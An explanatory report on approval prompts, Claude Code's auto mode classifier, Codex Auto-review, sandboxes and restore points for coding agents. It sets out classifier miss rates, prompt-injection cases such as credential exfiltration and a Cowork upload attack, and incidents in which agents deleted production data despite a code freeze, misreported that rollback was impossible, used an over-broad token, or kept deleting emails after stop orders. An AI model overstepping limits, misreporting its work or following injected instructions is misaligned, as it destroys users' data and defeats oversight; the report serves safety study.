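Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users to approve every file change and shell command, and many of them found ways to avoid the prompts. The most complete workaround is the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which starts a session in bypassPermissions mode, where the agent does nearly everything without asking. Anthropic supplied the flag, with a warning in its name, so this workaround takes no programming.

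The other way is to save broad allow rules. Someone tired of approving `python check_totals.py` and similar commands can allow everything that starts with `python`. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had written allow rules by June 2026, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and that a quarter of sessions started with prompts bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some time used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, though that figure includes both people who turned off prompts for one harmless test command and people who turned off all prompts.

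Anthropic gives a figure of 43% for interpreter-wide rules, such as the one for Python, but it's unclear whether that is a share of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If it's a share of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If it's a share of those who had written a rule, about half of them did, which would still be nearly a quarter of active users.

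OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users let every command beginning with `python` run without approval. One person's saved rules let Codex start another copy of itself with all restrictions off. These users worked at an AI company, so they probably knew of the risks but found the interruptions worse.

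Users also turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* likewise describes the data as more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything.

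Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the damage takes time, but `rm` can delete a folder in a moment. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, some of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves rather than growing trust, since Claude Code required manual approval by default.

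### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which the company took as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that users have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose Claude Code asks for approval 1,000 times, and 30 of those requests are for commands the user should refuse. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous commands. Telling the two apart requires knowing which commands they should have refused. Approval rates can also be high without boredom, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

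When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently do read and disagree when they have something to disagree with. But someone may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Users would also reject plans more often than single commands if most commands were fine and many plans needed changes.

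A better test is to show people a command that is certainly dangerous and count how many refuse it. Anthropic ran this test before it changed the default, but after it had built the replacement for the prompts.

### How auto mode handles a deletion

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so Claude Code allows them immediately, along with anything a narrow allow rule covers. It also allows most edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

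In the earlier example, the developer asked the agent to tidy up a project and the agent proposed `rm -rf build old-data`. This is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier even though both folders are inside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the contents of CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code also checks the repository before such a deletion and reports uncommitted work to the classifier. That report could include the survey results in `old-data` as files that were never saved to version control.

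The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

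The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would allow the action, the command runs. Otherwise, the model processes the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions never need the second stage.

A forced deletion of two folders would very probably reach the second stage. The classifier must then decide whether "tidy up" authorised deleting `old-data`. Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and the default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier should therefore block the command. The agent receives the reason for the block and can then delete only `build`, which the project can regenerate, or ask the developer.

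If the developer answers "delete `old-data`", the block can clear, because the message names the exact thing at risk. A general "you can delete things" isn't enough. But a developer who has forgotten that the folder contains the survey results would still lose them.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A separate check scans incoming files and web pages for injected instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier is supposed to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user approves them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

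Anthropic has kept adding to the rules. The June 2026 release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183* list new blocks on git commands that discard local work when the user hasn't asked to discard it.

### About nine misses in 52

In March, Anthropic published results for the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
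| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An overeager action serves the user's goal but exceeds what the user allowed. The second stage makes auto mode bearable by cutting wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

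The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is based on about nine misses in only 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so the percentages may be averages over repeated runs.

The way Anthropic collected these actions adds uncertainty that a confidence interval doesn't capture. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which may have inflated its score.

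In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), and the agent would overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier would identify this as destructive but treat the vague request as permission. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

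It concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August it was recommending auto mode as the starting point for nearly everyone. Justifying that recommendation required showing that few people review actions carefully.

### Testers approved most of the dangerous commands

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

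The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

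If each tester had also reviewed the commands auto mode allowed, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. People with a reason to care about the project might catch more, particularly if they saw only a few prompts a day.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. This decline fits the experiments on habituation, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even near the start. The students in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment did far better at the start, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse, whereas these testers had to recognise a danger nobody had mentioned.

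The testers also had little reason to worry, because the project wasn't theirs, it held nothing they would miss, and they may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them break anything. A developer reviewing a command that targets their own customer database has more at stake and knows what the database contains. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

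Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product it favoured. The announcement doesn't include the list of commands or the number of harmless ones auto mode blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though the March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode doesn't do that in ordinary work. Real developers would also have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The study is therefore good evidence that clicking through prompts gives poor protection against obvious dangers, but it doesn't show how well a careful owner would do.

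### Why flagged sessions are a weaker comparison

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

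These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule out that flagging explains the difference.

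Users had also chosen their own modes. In March, Anthropic advised users to keep reviewing by hand for high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice did their most dangerous work in Manual mode. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, since keen users may have switched first. The tester study avoids this problem because both reviewers judged the same commands.

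### From a preview to everyone's starting point

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for its Team plan and presented it as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. An administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Six months later, it was the default mode on every plan.

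| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode | How |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Team plan | Preview that users switch on |
| Early June | Users of Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Option |
| August 14 | Pro, Max and Team plans | Default |
| September 25 | Third-party providers, and users with telemetry off | Default |
| September 28 | Every remaining plan and provider, including Enterprise | Default |
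| Late October | Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Default |

The June step, which Anthropic (2026) described in a weekly digest, required users to set an environment variable. In early July, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks about each action from "default" to "Manual", according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. Six weeks later, that mode was no longer the default.

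Enterprise customers had longer to prepare. In August, Anthropic planned to change their default "in the coming month", but *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as their starting mode in late September. According to the September 28 release notes, Anthropic extended the new default to every plan, so Enterprise users of Claude Code now start in auto mode. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual. The late October change to other Claude apps excluded Enterprise, whose administrators are due to get an email before it reaches them.

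Anthropic has also retreated once. On September 29 it let some unattended runs start in auto mode, and version 2.1.302 returned them to Manual.

### What the default changes in users' own settings

The new default changes least for the users whose habit of skipping prompts led to it. Users who type the flag to skip permissions still get bypassPermissions mode, and those whose personal settings specify another starting mode keep that mode. Claude Code may ask these users once whether they want to switch, but they can decline. Anthropic's figures for bypassed sessions date from before the change, so they don't show how many users accepted.

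Users who stayed in Manual mode but saved very broad allow rules get more protection in auto mode, because it suspends those rules. It also suspends rules that allow anything a package manager can run or let the agent start other agents freely. Claude Code doesn't edit the settings file, and the rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force.

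Deny rules and ask rules also remain, so a team that wants a person to approve every push can add an ask rule for `git push` and leave the rest to the classifier. People would then see a few prompts about something they care about instead of hundreds about everything.

Users who had never changed a setting and did read their prompts now have to choose Manual mode to get back what they had. Nobody knows how many such users there were, because the 97% approval rate doesn't distinguish them from people who pressed Yes out of habit.

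Hightower (2026) writes in *Claude Code* that "A cloned repository cannot grant itself auto mode", because Claude Code ignores the auto mode setting in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, someone could publish code that loosened approval requirements for anyone who downloaded it.

Hightower accepts that the classifier does better than a tired reviewer but warns that it "is not a policy". Many companies list "the developer approves each action" among their controls, and that control lapsed when the default changed. Anthropic's announcement partly addresses this. Administrators can set a different starting mode or remove auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But Team customers had only a week's notice. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to decide first which mode each group of staff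 should start in and who may change it.

### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month after auto mode's preview and gave much the same reasons. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who wrote overly broad rules, approved commands they didn't understand, or switched to Full Access mode, which removes all of the environment's restrictions. They also mention that long tasks stall while the agent waits for someone to approve a routine web request.

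The main difference is that Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, for example to reach the network. Commands that stay inside the sandbox need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

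The reviewer also has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It receives the agent's messages and tool output, and it can run read-only checks. This helps when a command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in earlier output, but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

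In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of the most serious kinds of artificial prompt injection. The first figure isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83% on real overeager actions, because the companies used different cases and artificial ones may be easier to catch. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which people or other models misled the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

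Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with every approval prompt bypassed, which would be about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Almost all of the protection therefore came from the models, and auto mode had little left to stop. Auto-review made a bigger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so they may not apply to the current version.

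Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created a more demanding test by writing synthetic attacks on auto mode itself. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a repository is public.

### An independent test with vague requests

The least favourable results come from outside both companies. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They compared each action the agent sent for approval with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. An action was out of scope if it affected anything else.

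In one request, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files. An agent proposed deleting another person's files as well, and the automatic checker approved it.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
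| Permitted actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked once the request stated the limits | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, Claude Code blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the three checkers reliably distinguished the two. However, Claude's agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions than Codex's, so only 13 of its 128 tasks ended with a change the answer key forbade, compared with 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code.

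The commands involved help explain why these numbers differ so much from auto mode's 89%. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while the commands in this benchmark were ordinary deletions and restarts that were wrong only because of what they affected. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke, so no reviewer could have known the rule from that material.

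That is also the main objection to the benchmark, whose requests are deliberately vague, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. The samples are also small, and the checker's answers vary. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions, the checker missed ten on one occasion and sixteen on another. Yet people do write vague requests, and Anthropic's account of its misses in March describes the same difficulty. In an earlier test by Ji and colleagues on these tasks, which Yang and colleagues summarise, auto mode also approved most out-of-scope actions.

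Stronger models didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's and Alibaba's stronger models missed slightly more than the usual ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one action in 24, but it refused to answer every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, these refusals raised the number of permitted actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

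Adding a sentence to the request that stated its limits worked far better. When Yang and colleagues specified, for example, that the agent may delete only files that belong to alex and to one component, all three checkers made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. Codex still approved some actions that its reviewer had rated as poorly authorised, because it rated their potential damage as low. The agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, and in 384 runs none of them proposed an action labelled out of scope.

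The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits first, and Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when someone states only some of them. The developer with the survey results would have had to remember that `old-data` held something else before writing "delete only what the project can regenerate".

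## Where did sandboxes, restore points and database protections come from?

A person or a classifier can approve the wrong command. Sandboxes, restore points and separate databases for testing can limit or reverse the damage even if nobody notices the mistake in time. Programmers knew these techniques long before coding agents existed. Users sometimes applied them to agents by hand before a vendor built them in, but in other cases the vendor added them first.

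### Anthropic published a container for skipping prompts

A container is an enclosed environment with its own files and programs. If an agent inside one runs `rm -rf` on the home directory, it deletes only the container's home directory, which the developer can rebuild in a few minutes. The project folder is usually not protected, because the developer shares it with the container so the agent can work on it. In the tidy-up example, the agent would still have deleted the survey results.

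Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a ready-made container for Claude Code. Its firewall blocks outgoing connections except to services the agent needs, such as GitHub, the npm package registry and Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic wrote that these measures let people run Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It also warned that a malicious project could still send out anything inside the container, including the user's Claude Code credentials, and advised people to use it only with repositories they trust. Because the firewall allows traffic to GitHub, it would not stop such a project from sending files to an attacker's GitHub account.

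The template existed by March 25, 2025, when aledbf (2025) proposed a change to it. aledbf was an outside user who worked at Gitpod, a company that provides remote programming environments. aledbf had found that the vendor's firewall was too strict because it blocked the addresses from which the editor VS Code downloads extensions.

Other users built on Anthropic's template. The claude-code-sandbox project, from May 2025, included a copy of Anthropic's instructions for the template. PJUllrich described a container for projects in the Elixir programming language as "based on Anthropic's reference but made safer". It sends traffic through a well-tested proxy and makes files that contain passwords look empty to the agent. The security firm Trail of Bits built the container in *Claude Code in a devcontainer* so that its staff could review clients' code with prompts turned off.

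Some programmers probably ran Claude Code in their own containers before March 2025, since containers were already common. But Anthropic's guide doesn't mention these setups, and where people acknowledged borrowing, users had borrowed from Anthropic.

### Codex had a sandbox on Macs from its first day

OpenAI released Codex's command-line version on April 16, 2025. *openai/codex*, which the programmer Simon Willison published that day (2025), quotes the start of its main prompt, in which OpenAI told the model that it was working inside a sandbox. OpenAI's early instructions describe a mode called Full Auto, in which the agent edited files and ran commands without asking. On macOS, Codex blocked network access for every command in that mode and allowed it to write only to the current folder and temporary files, so users who gave up approval requests there got the sandbox automatically. On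 Linux, nothing confined the commands by default, and OpenAI recommended running Codex in a container. Codex also warned users who started Full Auto in a folder that Git wasn't tracking.

OpenAI supplied a script that set up such a container with a firewall. An early version gave the container's ordinary user a special `sudo` rule to start the firewall. Michael Bolin removed that access in April (OpenAI, 2025). An agent running under the same account might otherwise have used `sudo` to tamper with the firewall. The script's name, `init_firewall.sh`, differs by one character from Anthropic's `init-firewall.sh`, so OpenAI's programmers may have started from Anthropic's template.

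OpenAI added a sandbox to Codex before any user could ask for one. But Claude Code was already public, and Anthropic's template shows that people wanted to run it without permission prompts, so OpenAI could have learned of the need from Claude Code's users. Willison thought Codex looked like OpenAI's "version of Claude Code".

By November 2025, Codex had a built-in sandbox on Linux too, which used one kernel feature to restrict file access and another to block the network. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described the isolation as strong and noted that outgoing connections were still off by default.

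### Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%

In *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands on October 20, 2025, six months after Codex. The sandbox restricts both files and network connections. Anthropic explained that with only file limits, a command under an attacker's influence could read the user's login keys and send them away, and with only network limits, it could change files outside the sandbox and use them to escape. Commands inside the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list and asks the user about new ones.

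Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures how often users were interrupted, not how often accidents happened, and it applies only to people who use the sandbox.

Anthropic attributes the sandbox to approval fatigue, which it noticed within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It also promoted the sandbox as a way to limit the agent without "the overhead of spinning up and managing a container". Anthropic had evidently considered how people used containers, but it didn't go as far as crediting them with the idea.

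A test inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed why the network limit matters. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup steps but included instructions to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that blocks unknown addresses would have stopped the transfer no matter who requested it.

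If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can retry it outside, normally after the user or the classifier approves. But Anthropic explains that if a user has saved an allow rule for `curl`, a program that transfers data, Claude Code can retry a failed `curl` command without a prompt, and the command then runs unrestricted. The broad rules that users wrote to avoid prompts can therefore remove some of the sandbox's protection. Users can turn retries off.

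The sandbox is probably still off by default because it makes some work harder. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. On Windows it requires an added Linux layer, and some Ubuntu users must first change a security setting. Claude Code on the web avoids these obstacles because Anthropic controls the machines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported that Anthropic launched the web version alongside the sandbox and that it runs in isolated cloud environments with no setup by the user.

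### A virtual machine for people who don't read shell commands

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the real computer, the agent could see only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic chose this design because of who would use the product. A programmer may understand that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp`, but most office workers won't, so asking them to approve it gives little protection. Anthropic therefore made the boundary permanent instead of letting users decide on exceptions. Anthropic doesn't mention any requests for this, and its intended users were unlikely to ask for a virtual machine.

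Anthropic later moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent writes still ran inside it. Anthropic now uses this arrangement only for local sessions, which on the Pro and Max plans are tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026.

A virtual machine doesn't protect the folder the user shares with it. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write but not delete, though the agent could still overwrite a document with an empty one. Anthropic also requires the user to select "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes a file. This resembles `rm -i`, but the prompt should appear less often because it covers only permanent deletion.

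The first network rules also failed to stop files from leaving. They had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers, and someone outside the company reported how an attacker could exploit that. In the reported attack, a malicious document contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only the key for the user's session.

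### Aider turned a programmer's habit into a default

Git saves a snapshot of the files it tracks, called a commit, whenever the user tells it to. Programmers often commit before a risky change so that they can go back. Committing before starting an agent is the same practice, and it is too ordinary to trace to a first user.

Aider, a command-line coding assistant, automated git commits for AI edits. According to noze's *Aider*, it had this feature when Paul Gauthier released it in May 2023. By that November, the project's own description included the line that Aider "makes sure edits from GPT are committed to git" (Aider, 2023).

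Suppose a developer has half-finished changes in `prices.py` and asks Aider to fix a bug in the same file. Aider's *Git integration* explains that the tool first commits the developer's changes, then edits the file and commits its own edit separately. If the fix is bad, the developer can type `/undo`, which discards only the second commit. If Aider had committed both sets of changes together, undoing the fix would also have removed the developer's work.

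Aider makes these commits by default and offers to set up Git in a folder that lacks it. But it skips the Git hooks that many programmers use to check each commit for things like passwords, unless the user turns the hooks on.

Claude Code added built-in restore points, called checkpoints, in September 2025, and Cursor's agent has a similar feature. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days. Users can restore the code, the conversation or both. They don't need to know Git to use checkpoints, but checkpoints cover less than Git does. Anthropic says checkpoints usually miss edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) and recommends using Git as well. Anthropic doesn't say whether users' habit of committing to Git first inspired the feature.

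| What the agent did | Git commit made beforehand | Claude Code checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file with its own editing tool | Can restore it | Can restore it |
| Deleted a committed file with a shell command | Can restore it | Can't restore it |
| Deleted a file that Git never tracked, with a shell command | Can't restore it | Can't restore it |
| Deleted customers' addresses from a remote database | Can't restore them | Can't restore them |

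The last row matters most to a business. Suppose an agent writes a migration that removes the address column, then runs it on the live database. Rewinding deletes the migration file but doesn't bring back the addresses, which can be recovered only from a backup of the database. Rewinding may also cause a new fault, because the restored code expects a column that no longer exists.

### Eleven warnings and one database

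Replit runs an online service where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his business for people who run software companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and after some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed live business data.

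The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so it had the same weakness as a rule in CLAUDE.md. Lemkin's warnings repeated the instruction but didn't remove the model's access to the database.

That access was the larger problem. Software teams normally keep a development database of disposable test data separate from the production database that customers rely on. Lemkin's app used one database for both. SaaStr accepted some blame, writing that it had never thought the two would be the same. An experienced developer might have checked, but Replit's appeal is that people can build apps without a developer.

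Replit had a restore function, but Lemkin relied on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could undo it, and the agent wrongly said the function wouldn't work in this case. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data by hand. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that the company had backups and called restoring a project "one-click".

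Lemkin posted about the deletion on Friday, July 18, according to SFist (2025). On Sunday, Masad replied that Replit had seen Lemkin's post and had started separating development and production databases automatically. He also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode in which people could discuss work with the agent without risking live code. This is unusually direct evidence of what prompted a guardrail, because Masad, the head of the company, named the person and the accident.

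Replit now gives each app separate development and production databases. The `DATABASE_URL` setting points the program to the development database while the agent is working and to the production database in the published app. A deletion in the agent's session therefore affects only test data. For most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read-only copy. Users no longer need to type "don't touch production" to get this protection, though a developer can still publish a harmful change.

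### Separate environments weren't enough for PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, so PocketOS already had the kind of separation that Replit had introduced.

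It failed because of a token, a long code that lets a program use an account without a password. On the user's computer, the agent found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request for the disk holding the production database, and Railway carried it out immediately. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane also reported losing the backups stored with that disk.

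Railway already had a protection against this mistake, but only on its website. A customer who deleted a disk there had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that deleted one through the API, Railway's interface for other software, deleted it immediately. In a post that was online by April 29, at most five days after the accident, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Like Undo Send, the change postpones the action so that the user can cancel it.

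Railway recovered the data from separate backups it keeps for disasters such as a data centre fire. The deletion request hadn't reached those backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statements. Because the change came from Railway, which stored the data, it also protects customers who use other agents or make the same mistake in their own scripts.

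Tokens with narrower access already existed, but Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating tokens easily led people to the broadest kind, and Railway promised to review it. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion among Railway customers after the accident, one person had already added a separate backup and called the tokens' scope "pretty dangerous".

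A Railway customer had reported a similar loss about a month before the PocketOS incident. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent was supposed to analyse a connection error but deleted the database and the disk holding its data, including about 400 MB of production backups. The page shows no replies, only a change of status to "Solved". Railway may have helped privately, and the cause may have been different, but the API still deleted disks immediately when PocketOS's agent used it in April.

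### An instruction that disappeared from a full inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction to wait in the process, she explained in a post that Willison reproduced.

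OpenClaw then began clearing out old emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue typed several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she intervened at the machine. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

Yue's careful trial couldn't have revealed the fault, because a short conversation never needs condensing. Her orders to stop were also only messages to the model. A check outside the model, such as Cowork's confirmation prompt before permanent deletion, would still have worked after the instruction was gone. It isn't clear whether OpenClaw's developers changed the product as a result.

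### Accidents brought faster but narrower changes

| Change | What prompted it | Time until the vendor acted | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's separate databases | Lemkin's accident | Two days after his post | Rolled out automatically |
| Railway's 48-hour delay for the API | PocketOS's accident | At most five days | All customers |
| Claude Code's hooks | A public request | 88 days | Everyone, but users must write their own |
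| Claude Code's sandbox | Users tired of prompts | At least half a year | Users who switch it on |

The two companies that responded to accidents acted within days, and their customers didn't have to turn anything on. They were faster partly because they had less to build. Railway only had to extend an existing delay, and separate databases were already standard practice, whereas Anthropic had to design a way for hooks to work with every tool. Masad's figure of two days covers only the time until the rollout began, not until it reached every app.

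Publicity probably mattered too. Lemkin's and Crane's posts spread widely, and both companies responded publicly. The Railway customer who lost a database in March got no visible reply. Accidents that get no response are much harder to find, so these two cases almost certainly make vendors look more responsive than they usually are.

The changes were also narrow. Railway's delay applies when someone deletes a whole disk, but an agent with the database's password can still empty every table without deleting the disk. Hooks can block either command, but only if the user has thought to set them up.

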